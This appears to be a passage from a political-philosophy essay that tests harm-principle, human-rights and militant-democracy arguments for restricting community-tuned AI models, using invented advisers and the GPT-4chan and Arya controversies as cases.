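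Kazeev and Phan distinguish three tiers of adaptation and reject the third, which falls below their floor. Surface pluralism covers things like language, formality and religious holidays, on which a model should follow its users' customs. Legitimate trade-offs are real disagreements, such as how far to put family before personal ambition, on which a model may adapt its advice or present the range of reasonable views. Floor-violating pluralism would have a model help with a bribe because bribery is normal locally, or reproduce misogyny as often as a population expresses it.

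They also give a test for the middle tier. A value belongs there if no external benchmark shows one side to be right, and if a model can express either side while staying accurate, competent, honest and lawful. Suppose the school tutor tells the thirteen-year-old, correctly, that homosexuality is not an illness, that the law protects gay people and that many believers accept them, and then adds that the school's faith considers gay sex a grave wrong. No external benchmark shows whether the faith is right about that, and the tutor has misreported nothing, so its lesson seems to pass the test as a legitimate trade-off.

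Kazeev and Phan clearly don't want that result. They cite hostility to gay people as a value that conflicts with AI companies' public commitments, and they say the commitments that stop a model from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence are "non-pluralistic by design". Yet they say that values such as gender roles meet the first condition for a legitimate trade-off, which is that no external benchmark exists.

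They can't easily use competence to object to a lesson that makes gay pupils miserable, because they let the user's goal determine which outcomes count, and the school may want devout pupils more than contented ones. They treat a dispute over goals as another legitimate trade-off. Lawfulness doesn't help much either, because they define it as the predictable and uniform application of rules, and a state can apply a law against gay sex that way. They do keep safety limits on requests that are lawful but harmful, but those limits need a further account of harm, which the four parts of the floor don't provide.

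Their floor handles Arya's Holocaust denial well, but a truthful model that condemns a minority can still meet it. To exclude that model, they would have to add a premise about people's equal standing, which human rights supply. Even then, the tutor might be permitted, because the covenant protects parents' liberty to choose their children's religious and moral education. The pupil also has rights, and the treaties do not fully settle how to balance these against the parents' liberty.

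The news writer is a borderline case for both floors. Kazeev and Phan forbid output that is strategically incomplete to win approval, but they allow help with persuasion. The model may also have no information about what the party left out of its collection. Freedom of expression protects a party's right to publish its own side. OpenAI's rule on the balance of facts would prevent such one-sidedness in ChatGPT, which the party isn't using.

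### The charge that human rights are parochial

Many critics regard human rights as one more set of local values. In a 2001 article, *Savages, Victims, and Saviors*, the Kenyan-American legal scholar Makau Mutua argued that the human rights movement portrays Western institutions as rescuing victims from savage non-Western states and cultures. He traces the movement's norms to European liberalism and wants other cultures to help rebuild them, though he doesn't defend despots. A San Francisco company that trains its model to correct Afghan elders would closely resemble the Western rescuers he criticizes, which may be one reason to answer questions about jirgas as OpenAI does.

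In the 1990s Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia made a related case for "Asian values", claiming that Asian societies put order, family and community ahead of individual liberty. Asian governments meeting in Bangkok in 1993 accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to bear in mind differences in region, history, culture and religion. States have also limited their commitments through reservations, which are declarations that they don't accept some part of a treaty. Many made reservations to CEDAW, and several cited Islamic law when they rejected some or all of its article on marriage. States therefore haven't all formally agreed on rights in marriage, the subject the marriage adviser deals with.

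The American political scientist Jack Donnelly replies that people developed human rights as protection against modern states and markets. The rights didn't grow naturally out of Western culture, which did without them for most of its history. Because modern states and markets now exist nearly everywhere, people nearly everywhere need the protection. He calls this "relative universality" and leaves room for countries to interpret and apply the rights differently. His argument is strongest for rights against the state, such as freedom from torture. It less obviously explains why a wife needs protection from her husband's authority, which is much older than modern states and markets.

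Kazeev and Phan face the same objection to their own floor. They concede that it comes from a particular tradition, but answer that accuracy and competence are checked against something other than a population's preferences. A defender of women's equality can't give that answer, because no measurement shows that people are equal in standing.

The history is also more mixed than the charge suggests. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, is credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in Article 1 of the Universal Declaration. Saudi Arabia objected to the freedom to change one's religion and abstained from the final vote, while Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended that freedom by quoting the Quran. But much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote, so the declaration's adoption is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than its admirers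 sometimes claim.

It also matters who speaks for a culture. The Indian economist Amartya Sen objected that Asia is too varied to have one set of values, and that authoritarian leaders were poor judges of what its people wanted. The same doubt applies to the elders who chose the marriage adviser's training examples.

Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-American scholar of Islamic law, thinks human rights will last in Muslim societies only if Muslims find grounds for them within Islam. He follows his teacher Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, whom Sudan executed for apostasy in 1985. Taha held that the Quran's earlier verses, from Mecca, contain its lasting message of equality and freedom, while many of the later ones, from Medina, addressed the circumstances of their time. Most Muslim jurists reject this method. Other reformers have had more success with more conventional arguments. Morocco's family code of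 2004 ended a wife's legal duty to obey her husband. Women's groups had campaigned for years, and the king presented the reform to parliament in Islamic terms. A marriage adviser trained on the reformers' arguments would also be a community model, and it could advise the woman to take the job while keeping her religion.

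## The view that only harm justifies a limit

Kazeev and Phan's floor does not define harm. An older view, the harm principle, would restrict a community model only to prevent harm. Neuman (2026) writes in *Justice After Identity* that aligning AI with human values requires some way to separate legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. The harm principle is the best-known attempt to do so.

### Mill and the corn-dealer

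The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to force him. Mill applied this principle to public opinion as well as law, since neighbours can tyrannise people too. It therefore limits what a church may do to punish its members, as well as when a government may close down the church's model. Mill allowed people to avoid someone they disapprove of and warn others about him, but not to "parade the avoidance", so it is unclear whether his principle permits organised shunning.

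On this view, only harm can justify interference, but it doesn't always do so. When one candidate gets a job, the others lose something they wanted, but Mill thought society should protect them only against fraud, treachery and force.

He was especially permissive about speech. He thought people should be free to profess any doctrine, however immoral others think it, unless the circumstances turn it into instigation. In his example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but someone who shouts it to an angry crowd outside a corn-dealer's house, or hands it round there on a placard, may deserve punishment. The newspaper's readers have time to think and to hear the dealer's answer before they do anything, whereas the crowd is already at the dealer's house and can act at once.

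The harm principle applies to a model's outputs, considered together with who receives them and when. Suppose a model writes "Apostates betray their families" for a student's essay on religious attitudes. That harms nobody. But if the same model sends the sentence to a group of men looking for a particular apostate, and adds his address, it helps them attack him. The weights are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell the harmless use from the harmful one by inspecting them.

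Mill allowed one exception when he discussed poisons. If people used poison only for murder, the state could rightly ban its manufacture. Because poison also has useful purposes, he preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and stated purpose. A model that could only track down apostates would be like a poison with no innocent use, but the marriage adviser, the school tutor and the news writer all have innocent uses.

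### Feinberg on harm and offence

*Harm and Offense Today* (2024) questions whether Mill gave harm a reasonably clear meaning. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined it more precisely as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. A person has an interest in something, such as her health, income or reputation, if she stands to gain or lose by how it fares. A setback is wrongful if it violates her rights. Feinberg writes that only human beings can invade an interest, although an earthquake can defeat one.

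Suppose the woman with the job offer reads the marriage adviser's reply and turns the job down. She loses income, which is a setback, but nobody has wronged her if the choice was really hers. If the adviser instead wrote to the employer and turned down the job in her name, she would suffer the same loss, and somebody would have wronged her. Feinberg also accepted what College of Charleston's *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law* calls "weak paternalism", which lets others step in when a self-harming choice isn't truly voluntary. It is hard to say how much pressure would make her choice involuntary.

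Feinberg (1988), in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, treats offence separately from harm. Feelings such as disgust, shock and embarrassment are unpleasant but needn't set back anyone's interests. He still counts preventing them as a relevant reason for a legal ban. Mill mostly excluded that reason, although he would have let the law forbid public indecency.

Since almost everything offends somebody, Feinberg restricted the offence principle heavily. According to Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5*, the offence must be serious and violate someone's rights, and the law must weigh the interests of both sides. Punishments should be light, like a parking ticket. The principle might justify a small fine for a bot that posts obscene abuse in public threads. The case against the marriage adviser is much weaker, because only the person who asked can see the answers. MIT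 OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes his dilemma for people who want to punish harmless acts they never see but are offended to hear about. Either they rely on offence, which is a weak reason when nobody has to look, or they want the law to punish immorality as such, which Feinberg rejected as illiberal.

### Five kinds of output

The table extends the three invented cases to tasks that their operators might add. "No limit" means that the harm principle gives no reason for a restriction, and "Limit" means that it gives one, though the drawbacks of enforcement could still outweigh that reason.

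| Output | Marriage adviser | School tutor | News writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a doctrine | Says that wives should obey their husbands. No limit: readers can reject an opinion | Tells a visitor what the faith teaches about homosexuality. No limit: the visitor is free to disagree | Says that immigration ruins towns. No limit: opponents can reply elsewhere |
| Advising a consenting adult member | Tells the woman to refuse the job. No limit: she may refuse it, so others may advise her to | Tells a father to beat his gay son. Limit: the father consents, but the son doesn't | Urges members to boycott a rival's shop. No limit: the owner has no right to their custom |
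| Teaching a child | Tells a girl of fourteen to leave school and marry. Limit: she loses her education before she can judge the advice | Teaches that homosexuality is a grave wrong. Unclear: the verdict depends on the damage to gay pupils and on how far parents' rights extend | Supplies a school's only lessons on current affairs. Limit: pupils can't know what the lessons leave out |
| Writing to or about a target | Refuses the job in the woman's name. Limit: the deception costs her the job | Tells a pupil's parents that he asked about being gay. Limit: this breaks his confidence and may expose him to punishment | Falsely reports that a named doctor takes bribes. Limit: the lie damages her reputation and income |
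| Making a decision | Rejects married women as bookkeepers. Limit: they lose work for a reason unrelated to the job | Marks down a gay pupil's maths. Limit: he loses a grade he earned | Picks party members to write its editorials. No limit: outsiders have no right to speak for the party |

Mill's rule covers the marriage adviser's reply: "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do." He left undecided only whether the rule protects people who make a living by encouraging what society considers an evil, such as gambling-house keepers. A free adviser doesn't raise this question, but a company that sold subscriptions to an adviser might.

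Mill called husbands' power over their wives almost despotic and wanted wives to have the same legal rights and protection as everybody else. He was also appalled by Mormon polygamy. But as long as the Mormons let dissatisfied members leave and didn't attack anyone else, he thought outsiders should send missionaries rather than silence the Mormons' teachers. The modern equivalent would be to offer women in the church a rival AI adviser.

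Mill excluded what he called "backward states of society" from the harm principle, and thought despotism was a legitimate way to improve "barbarians". His present-day followers have to drop that exception, or any government could label a community backward and take over its models.

The principle allows interference with children for their own good. Mill wanted the state to make sure that every child gets an education, but not to decide what the child believes. He thought public examinations on religion or politics should test whether pupils know who holds an opinion and on what grounds, and that parents should remain free to have their own religion taught at the same school. On this view, the state could examine the thirteen-year-old on the arguments for gay equality, and the tutor could still tell him that they are mistaken. The tutor's lesson would then not be his only source, but it would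 be no less hurtful if he is gay.

Mill considered suppressing facts and arguments one of the gravest offences in a debate, but he wanted no law against it. His first reason was that people do it in good faith all the time, so misconduct is hard to prove. That reason is weaker for the news writer, since anyone who could inspect the party's collection of documents would see that it contains no replies from opponents. His other reason, which still applies, was that people usually want to restrain unfair argument only when it attacks the prevailing opinion. A dominant party would therefore probably use such a law against its critics.

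A decision, unlike a statement of doctrine, directly changes someone's situation. A model that writes "married women belong at home" has expressed an opinion, but if an employer uses that sentence to sort applications, a woman loses a job. The harm principle justifies a limit here only if she has a right to equal consideration for bookkeeping work, and the church may claim a right to choose its own staff. Under Feinberg's definition, deciding which setbacks are wrongful requires an account of people's rights. On these points, the harm principle faces the same disputes about rights as the human-rights floor.

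### GPT-4chan and marginal harm

Part of the argument over GPT-4chan was about what its critics had to prove. In *Decision to Post*, on the model's Hugging Face page, Kathryn Cramer (posting as KCramer) asked why Kilcher had let his bots write some 30,000 unfiltered messages. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, agreed that there was nothing wrong with building and testing such a model, but objected that anyone could download it. Kilcher had already used it to expose a forum with many teenage users to abuse without their knowledge or consent, which she thought demonstrated the risk. Her proposal, which resembles Mill's register for poisons, was that researchers should register, describe their project and sign an agreement, as they do for some medical data.

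Kilcher replied by demanding a concrete instance of harm that access to GPT-4chan had caused and that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" couldn't also cause. Oakden-Rayner had made her case before this demand, and she didn't return to the discussion to answer it. Mellor quotes Kilcher's complaint that he had asked her twice and that she was ignoring him. A user on Hugging Face wrote that the main danger was the enormous number of messages someone could produce automatically. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots had strengthened 4chan's echo chamber and might have pushed somebody "over the edge", but he offered no actual case.

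Kilcher was asking for evidence of marginal harm, which is the harm that happens with a model minus the harm that would have happened without it. If a troll could get equally vile posts from GPT-J with no more effort, releasing GPT-4chan makes no difference to his victims, and a ban would restrict researchers without protecting them.

This is a fair test of the decision to release the model, but a poor defence of the posting. Without Kilcher's bots, nobody would have posted those particular messages, and the bots could join a conversation, which a list of swear words can't do. Kilcher said the experiment wasn't at issue on Hugging Face, which only stored the model. Even for the release, the comparison should include effort, because a troll might have to try many prompts to get from GPT-J what GPT-4chan produces at once.

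The test has a more general weakness. If five models can write equally good threats, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing their model would change nothing. All five therefore escape blame under the test, although the victims would be better off if all five withdrew. Something similar happens when each contribution is too small to notice. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who together cause agony, though each only presses a button that increases every victim's pain imperceptibly.

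Suppose one hateful message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of provoking an assault. Hardly anyone would ban it, but if the chances are independent, 30,000 such messages have about a 26% chance of provoking at least one assault (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^30,000). If the chance per message is zero, the total is also zero. People who argue that small risks add up therefore still need evidence that individual messages carry some risk, and Ring's remark provided none.

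Mill accepted at least one limit on acts that are harmless individually but harmful when many people do them. He thought the law might guarantee workers a day off, because if everyone worked on Sundays, they would end up doing seven days' work for six days' pay. Once enough people chose to work, the others would lose the choice not to. The same reasoning suggests limiting how many messages a bot may post, or requiring it to identify itself, before banning messages for what they say.

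### Waldron and Langton

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses a wider notion of harm in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He imagines a Muslim father walking with his children when they come across a sign telling people not to serve Muslims or let them in. In a decent society, he argues, people can go to work or the shops assured that others accept them as members in good standing. Hateful signs and leaflets damage that assurance for their targets, which is a harm beyond hurt feelings, and they show other bigots that they are not alone. He compares the damage to a slow poison that accumulates word by word, so he doesn't need to show that any one leaflet caused an attack.

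Waldron's argument applies best to the news writer. If the several hundred stories it writes each day regularly presented a minority as criminals, members of that minority might reasonably doubt that they were welcome in the town, even if every story was accurate. The marriage adviser's replies are private, so Waldron's argument gives much less reason to restrict them.

The philosopher Rae Langton argues in "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts" (1993), a paper about pornography, that some speech is itself an act of subordination. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa enacted that Black people could not vote, his words took away their vote. In her account, speech subordinates people if it ranks them as inferior, legitimates discrimination against them or deprives them of rights. The speaker also needs authority, so someone at a bus stop who says the same words doesn't change anyone's rights.

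Her account clearly covers a model that rejects married women for a job. It may also cover the school tutor, since the school has given it authority over pupils, and the adviser, since members accept the church's authority on marriage. But if it covers the adviser, it also covers the minister, who has more authority than the adviser when he preaches the same doctrine.

Critics reply that defining harm this widely could justify forbidding almost anything. Mill rejected a similar argument from a temperance society, which claimed that the sale of alcohol invaded its secretary's "social rights" to security, equality and moral development. He called the principle monstrous because it gave everyone a right that everyone else behave perfectly, and so could justify any violation of liberty. A conservative church could likewise demand a ban on a feminist AI adviser by arguing that it lowers the standing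 of mothers who stay at home.

Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher, counts any breach of a duty as harm and gives the state a duty to promote good lives, as Tahzib explains in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle and other mid-level*. On this reading, the harm principle is compatible with extensive state promotion of the good life, even though people usually cite the principle against it.

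*Hate-Speech Bans are at Odds with Central Principles of Liberalism* (2024) would allow a law against a communication only if the communication is a serious wrong for reasons that don't depend on its being communication. Reiff (2024) disagrees in *The liberal conception of free speech and its limits*. He bases free speech on the broader liberal value of freedom and argues that regulating hate speech or disinformation need not infringe it. Waldron's notion can survive Mill's objection if it covers only public attacks on people's basic standing and leaves their beliefs open to ridicule. Langton's is harder to keep narrow, because nearly every strict religion teaches with authority.

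### Article 20(2) and the Rabat test

According to Howard (2019), most developed democracies, including Britain, Germany and India, have laws against inciting hatred, but American courts would strike such laws down. Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the covenant with a reservation that protects its own free-speech law.

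Incitement to hostility or discrimination covers more than Mill's example of an agitator addressing an angry crowd outside a corn-dealer's house. The Spectator's *The tweet police* points out that Mill didn't say the state could punish the agitator for inciting hatred against corn-dealers or for libelling them. In other writings, though, Mill accepted restrictions on private libel.

Article 20(2) doesn't list sex or sexual orientation, so it doesn't require states to ban anything the marriage adviser says about wives or the school tutor says about gay people. Some national laws add other grounds. According to United Nations guidance, states may also restrict speech that falls below the Article 20(2) threshold if the restriction is set out in law and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as protecting equality.

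In October 2012 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, brought experts together in Rabat, Morocco, to clarify the article. Their Rabat Plan of Action, which appears in English in OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas para los Derechos* (2013), distinguishes between speech that deserves criminal punishment, speech that deserves at most a civil or administrative penalty, and speech that is merely intolerant. It suggests defining hatred as an intense and irrational emotion of enmity or detestation, and incitement as a statement that creates an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence. The experts wanted narrow definitions because they found that states often fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities.

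They proposed a six-part test for criminal cases. Suppose that, on the evening after a fatal stabbing, the news writer combines a party official's remarks with a local rumour. It sends out a message that the town's Muslims hid the killer and that readers should go to the mosque tonight and drive them out.

1. Context: the stabbing has made people angry, and somebody attacked the same mosque last year. This part is met.
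2. Speaker: the party runs the town council, and its supporters trust it. The relevant standing is the party's, since the model has none of its own. This part is met.
3. Intent: negligence and recklessness are not enough. A court can't try the model, so it has to look at the people behind it. If an official ordered or approved the message in order to stir up hatred, this part is met. If the party let the news writer publish without anyone reading its output, the party was probably only reckless, and this part fails.
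4. Content and form: the message accuses a religious group and calls directly for action, with a place and a time. This part is met.
5. Extent: the court considers the size of the audience and the frequency and quantity of the messages. The news writer sent forty versions to 20,000 phones. This part is met, and it gives some weight to accumulation, which Kilcher's test ignores.
6. Likelihood: nobody has to have attacked the mosque, but the court must find a reasonable probability that the message would succeed in inciting action, with a fairly direct causal link. A crowd is already gathering. This part is met.

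The United Nations tells its field staff that a statement must meet all six criteria to count as a crime. Intent is one of them, so a party that wants such messages sent has a reason not to read them first. A pamphleteer who wrote the same words himself could hardly claim that he hadn't read them. OHCHR also publishes the experts' recommendation that people who suffer actual harm from incitement should have a remedy, such as damages. States could also impose an administrative fine on parties that publish automated messages without checking them, which wouldn't require proof that anyone meant to incite a riot.

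## The view that a free society may refuse tools to the intolerant

Under the harm principle, anyone who wants to restrict a community model has to show whom it harms. A different argument for restriction is that a free society has to protect its own survival. If a movement would abolish other people's freedom once it had power, nobody owes it the means of getting that power, which may include a capable language model. People who argue this way usually cite Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, but they often leave out his view that suppressing intolerant ideas is unwise as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check.

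### Popper's footnote

Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who left Vienna the year before the Nazis took over, stated the paradox in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, including people who are out to destroy it, they will destroy both the society and its tolerance. The political scientist Yascha Mounk points out in Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* that the paradox appears in note 4 to chapter 7, and that Popper barely returned to it.

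Popper then adds that he doesn't want to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as other people can answer them with argument and public opinion keeps them in check. He claims a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their followers may refuse to argue, and their leaders may forbid them to listen to rational argument and teach them to reply with "fists or pistols". Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* discusses a popular cartoon that paraphrases parts of the note but omits Popper's condition that suppression is for cases where argument and public opinion fail.

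James Kierstead and Michael Johnston, quoted in China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025), conclude that Popper was open to all sorts of ideas and objected only to shutting down debate by force. That is mostly right, but Popper's note ends by saying that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law and that incitement to intolerance should be a crime. He compares this to inciting murder, kidnapping or a revival of the slave trade, so he probably had persecution in mind rather than rude opinions, though he left room for a broader reading. *On the Paradox of Tolerance* criticizes both the far left and the far right for abusing the passage.

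The paradox is also less of a logical puzzle than its name suggests. Lowe says that the possibility of a democracy voting to end democracy raises a question about how stable democracies are, not whether the idea of democracy is coherent. The same is true of tolerance. Whether the intolerant will destroy a tolerant society depends on how strong they are, and Popper doesn't say in his note how to judge their strength.

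### Rawls on when the danger is real

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls separates two questions that the popular version treats as one. The first is whether an intolerant sect may complain if others restrict it. Rawls thinks not, because people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept. On this view, a church that would shut down its rivals' models has no grounds for complaint if somebody shuts down its own.

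The sect's hypocrisy doesn't by itself give anyone the right to restrict it. Its members are still citizens under a constitution that gives everyone equal liberty, and the other citizens have a duty to uphold that constitution. Rawls therefore lets the other citizens restrict the sect only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. He expected that an intolerant sect would tend to become more tolerant under free institutions, unless it began very strong or grew very fast.

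On this view, Patten is right that intolerant groups contradict themselves when they demand neutral treatment, but this doesn't justify a ban. Some liberals would tolerate more than Rawls did. McKinnon (2013), in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, argues that a Rawlsian state should tolerate certain types of citizen even when they threaten its stability.

### Loewenstein and Kelsen

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict groups that use its freedoms to abolish it. Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, named it in the 1930s. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) argued that fascism was a technique for gaining power rather than a real ideology. Fascists stood for election, used free speech to discredit the government, and built private armies while claiming to obey the law. Democrats allowed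 this because they thought they had to offer every party the same rights. Loewenstein wanted democracies to fight back, even if this meant temporarily suspending fundamental rights.

Loewenstein thought laws could defeat fascism even though they had failed to stamp out liberalism and socialism. Ideas survive suppression, he argued, but fascism was a technique, and a government can defeat a technique by taking away the devices it relies on. His *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937) lists fourteen kinds of measure, from banning parties to training a political police. By his count, ten countries banned political uniforms between 1933 and 1936. Finland let its fascist party keep competing in elections after 1934 but banned uniforms and private armies, and he reports that the party became insignificant. This is probably the best precedent for refusing a movement its tools while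 leaving its members free to speak and vote. But Loewenstein was an advocate writing only three years later, and he couldn't show that the bans caused the party's decline.

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist of Jewish origin, disagreed with Loewenstein even though the Nazis had driven him from his post in Cologne. Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, trace his position to his view that nobody can know absolute values. On that view, a state must give equal regard to every political opinion and let the majority decide. Kelsen wrote in 1932 that a democracy that asserts itself against the majority's will "has stopped being a democracy". He saw that a people might vote away its own freedom and thought democrats had to accept that risk.

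Kelsen did want the law to forbid force, but not peaceful opinion. He admitted that it can be hard to tell spreading ideas from preparing a coup. Baume and Ragazzoni doubt that anyone can separate speech from action as he proposed. They also find that few theorists today accept his whole position, although some empirical studies suggest that militant measures do more harm than good.

### How courts turned the doctrine into a test

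West Germany wrote militant democracy into its constitution, which allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. In 1956 the court banned the Communist Party, which had won about 2% of the vote at the previous federal election. The judges held that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future.

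The court dropped that rule in 2017, when the chamber that represents Germany's state governments asked it to ban the far-right NPD. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the NPD was working systematically towards an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans that would have deprived minorities of most of their rights. But the judges unanimously refused the ban because they found no "specific and weighty indications" that the party might succeed. It had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and no other party in the federal or state parliaments would form a coalition with it.

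The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) states in its headnotes that banning a party does not ban views or an ideology. The judges treat the use of force as a weighty sign that a party may achieve its aims. They give the same weight to an "atmosphere of fear" that a party creates in a particular area, if it is likely to stop people there from taking part freely in politics. The NPD had come close to dominating one tiny village, Jamel, which the court treated as a special case. The court left ordinary threats and intimidation to the police and the criminal law.

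The Turkish case was almost the opposite, because the party was clearly strong. Refah Partisi, the Welfare Party, held the most seats in Turkey's parliament, and Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey* mentions a 1997 poll that projected it would win up to 67% of the vote at the next election. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the party for activities contrary to secularism. The party complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for Turkey in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). Three of the seven judges who first heard the case thought the ban disproportionate, according to ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, but the seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber upheld it unanimously. According to the summary in Law and Pluralism's *Refah Partisi and Others v. Turkey*, the court reasoned that a state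 may ban a party whose programme seeks a state based on sharia, and may do so without waiting to intervene.

The judges also objected to Refah's idea that each religious community should live under its own laws, which is fairly close to Kukathas's federation of communities. They thought this would stop the state from guaranteeing everyone's rights impartially. A church's AI adviser is a milder case, since its advice has no legal force.

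Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights expresses a similar idea. ECHR Blog's *Case-Law Guide on Article 17 ECHR* (2019) quotes the text, which says no state, group or person may claim a right under the Convention to do anything "aimed at the destruction" of other people's Convention rights. The article doesn't ban anything itself, but a group that falls under it can't rely on the Convention to defend itself. The German Communists lost their complaint on this ground in 1957. In Refah's case, the judges relied on the article about freedom of association and saw no need to consider Article 17 separately, according to the press release in Daughters of Ataturk's *ECHR Judgment on the Welfare Party* (2008). The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 17* includes a more recent case, in which the court in 2023 rejected the complaint of a senior Greek churchman convicted over a blog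 that incited violence against homosexuals.

### A test for realigned models

None of these writers and judges had AI models in mind. The following test is a new application of their ideas, and none of them proposed it. A free society may refuse a model to a group if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Aim: the group wants to abolish other people's equal liberty, or the institutions that protect it. Disapproving of how they live isn't enough.
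2. Force or deceit: the group uses or prepares force, or deceives people in ways that stop them from answering it with argument.
3. Capacity: there is specific evidence that the group might succeed, at least locally.

Rawls, Article 17 and the German judges support the condition about aim, and Rawls and the 2017 ruling support the one about capacity. Popper and Kelsen supply the condition about force. Extending their view to deceit is reasonable. Loewenstein described leaders who pretended to respect the law and hid their calculations from their own followers. And if one program invents ten worried neighbours and writes a letter from each, the person who receives the letters has no real neighbours to argue with.

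The test is stricter than German law or the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, neither of which requires a party to use force or deceit before a state may ban it. But dropping that requirement would remove the condition Popper attached to his paradox of tolerance.

A model has no political aims of its own, so the test has to examine those of the people who run it. Under the German rules for attributing statements to a party, what leaders say and what appears in party publications generally count as the party's own, but an ordinary member's conduct counts only if it recognisably expresses the party's will. A model that a group trains and offers to the public is rather like a party publication. But if one husband coaxes a threat out of the marriage adviser, that gives a court very little evidence of what the church wants.

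### What the test catches

Kilcher's bots clearly deceived the users of 4chan, but he had no plan to abolish anyone's rights, and the messages gave him no power outside the board. GPT-4chan therefore does not meet the criteria of aim and capacity, so any case against it has to be based on harm.

Arya is a closer case, because its reported instructions about the Holocaust and the "great replacement" express hostility to Jews and migrants, and Gab also chose to offer a Hitler character. But the German judges treated a party's similarity to National Socialism as evidence of its aims, not as a sufficient reason to ban it. It would take more evidence to show that Gab wants to strip people of their rights. In testing, Arya pushed back only when prompts turned to violence. Its answers about the Holocaust are false, but its owner may believe them, and the account on X at least carried Gab's name.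 As for capacity, nine million views don't show that Gab has nine million supporters. The judges thought the NPD had no prospect of success even though it had thousands of members and 367 seats on local councils.

The marriage adviser does not meet the test's criterion on aim if its church accepts that women have the same legal rights as men and only urges wives not to use some of them. The adviser is also open about whose teaching it follows. It may strongly influence the woman with the job offer, but the test measures danger to a free society and covers little of what happens within a marriage. The exception is a place where the church is so dominant that dissenters are afraid to vote or speak, which might amount to the atmosphere of fear the German court described.

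For the school tutor, the answer depends on what the schools want the law to say. Teaching that homosexuality is a grave wrong only expresses disapproval. Campaigning to make it a crime again would meet the condition about aim, but a peaceful campaign would not meet the one about force or deceit. Also telling pupils never to listen to anyone who disagreed probably wouldn't be enough, because Popper mentions leaders who forbid their followers to hear arguments but pairs this with teaching them to use violence. But a tutor that urged pupils to beat up a gay classmate would be much like the Greek churchman's blog.

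The news writer described so far doesn't meet all three conditions. Leaving out opponents' replies is unfair, but it isn't a plan to end democracy, and the party does print its name, though in small type. The news writer could meet all three if the party intended to cancel elections once it won, had the model write thousands of letters from invented citizens, and stood at 35% in the polls. A state would then have a serious argument for denying the party the model. The movement that tunes a model to find apostates and drive them out of town would also meet the conditions if it had enough followers to do it.

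The popular version of the paradox would justify denying software to the church and the schools simply because they are intolerant, and arguably to most of the people who told pollsters that society shouldn't accept homosexuality. The stricter test wouldn't justify refusing any of the five models as they stand.

### Who names the intolerant

Somebody has to decide which groups meet the test, and Loewenstein's own examples are not reassuring. A 1933 Czechoslovak law let the government dissolve any party whose activity it thought likely to endanger the republic, though a court had the final decision. In Austria, Engelbert Dollfuss outlawed subversive movements of every kind in May 1933. Nine months later he crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. Loewenstein condemned that, but he praised Estonia's president, Konstantin Päts, for preserving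 democracy by undemocratic methods. He expected the emergency in Estonia to be temporary, but Päts was still in power and parties were still illegal when Soviet troops occupied the country in 1940.

Democracies with stronger institutions have misused the idea too. e-flux Conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises an article by the historian Udi Greenberg, who finds that the doctrine was influential in the American government during the Second World War. That government held Japanese Americans and thousands of people from Latin America in camps. The doctrine made preventive detention easier to defend as a democratic measure, though its influence doesn't prove that it caused the detentions.

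In Germany, judges decide whether to ban a party after hearing both sides, and they sometimes refuse. The NPD had lawyers and an oral hearing, and it won. A company that closes a group's account usually offers no comparable process. This matters more when few other companies could supply the group.

The capacity condition creates a harder problem because it protects small parties, which pose little danger, but allows courts to dissolve large ones that many citizens support. If the poll about Refah was roughly right, Turkey's judges dissolved the party that most voters might have chosen. Kelsen would say that Turkey then ceased to be a democracy in the relevant respect. A defender can reply that a majority has no right to abolish everyone else's liberty, and that a state that waits until the party governs may no longer be able to stop it. Because the condition counts against popular parties,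 courts should demand strong evidence of a party's aim before they consider its popularity.

 

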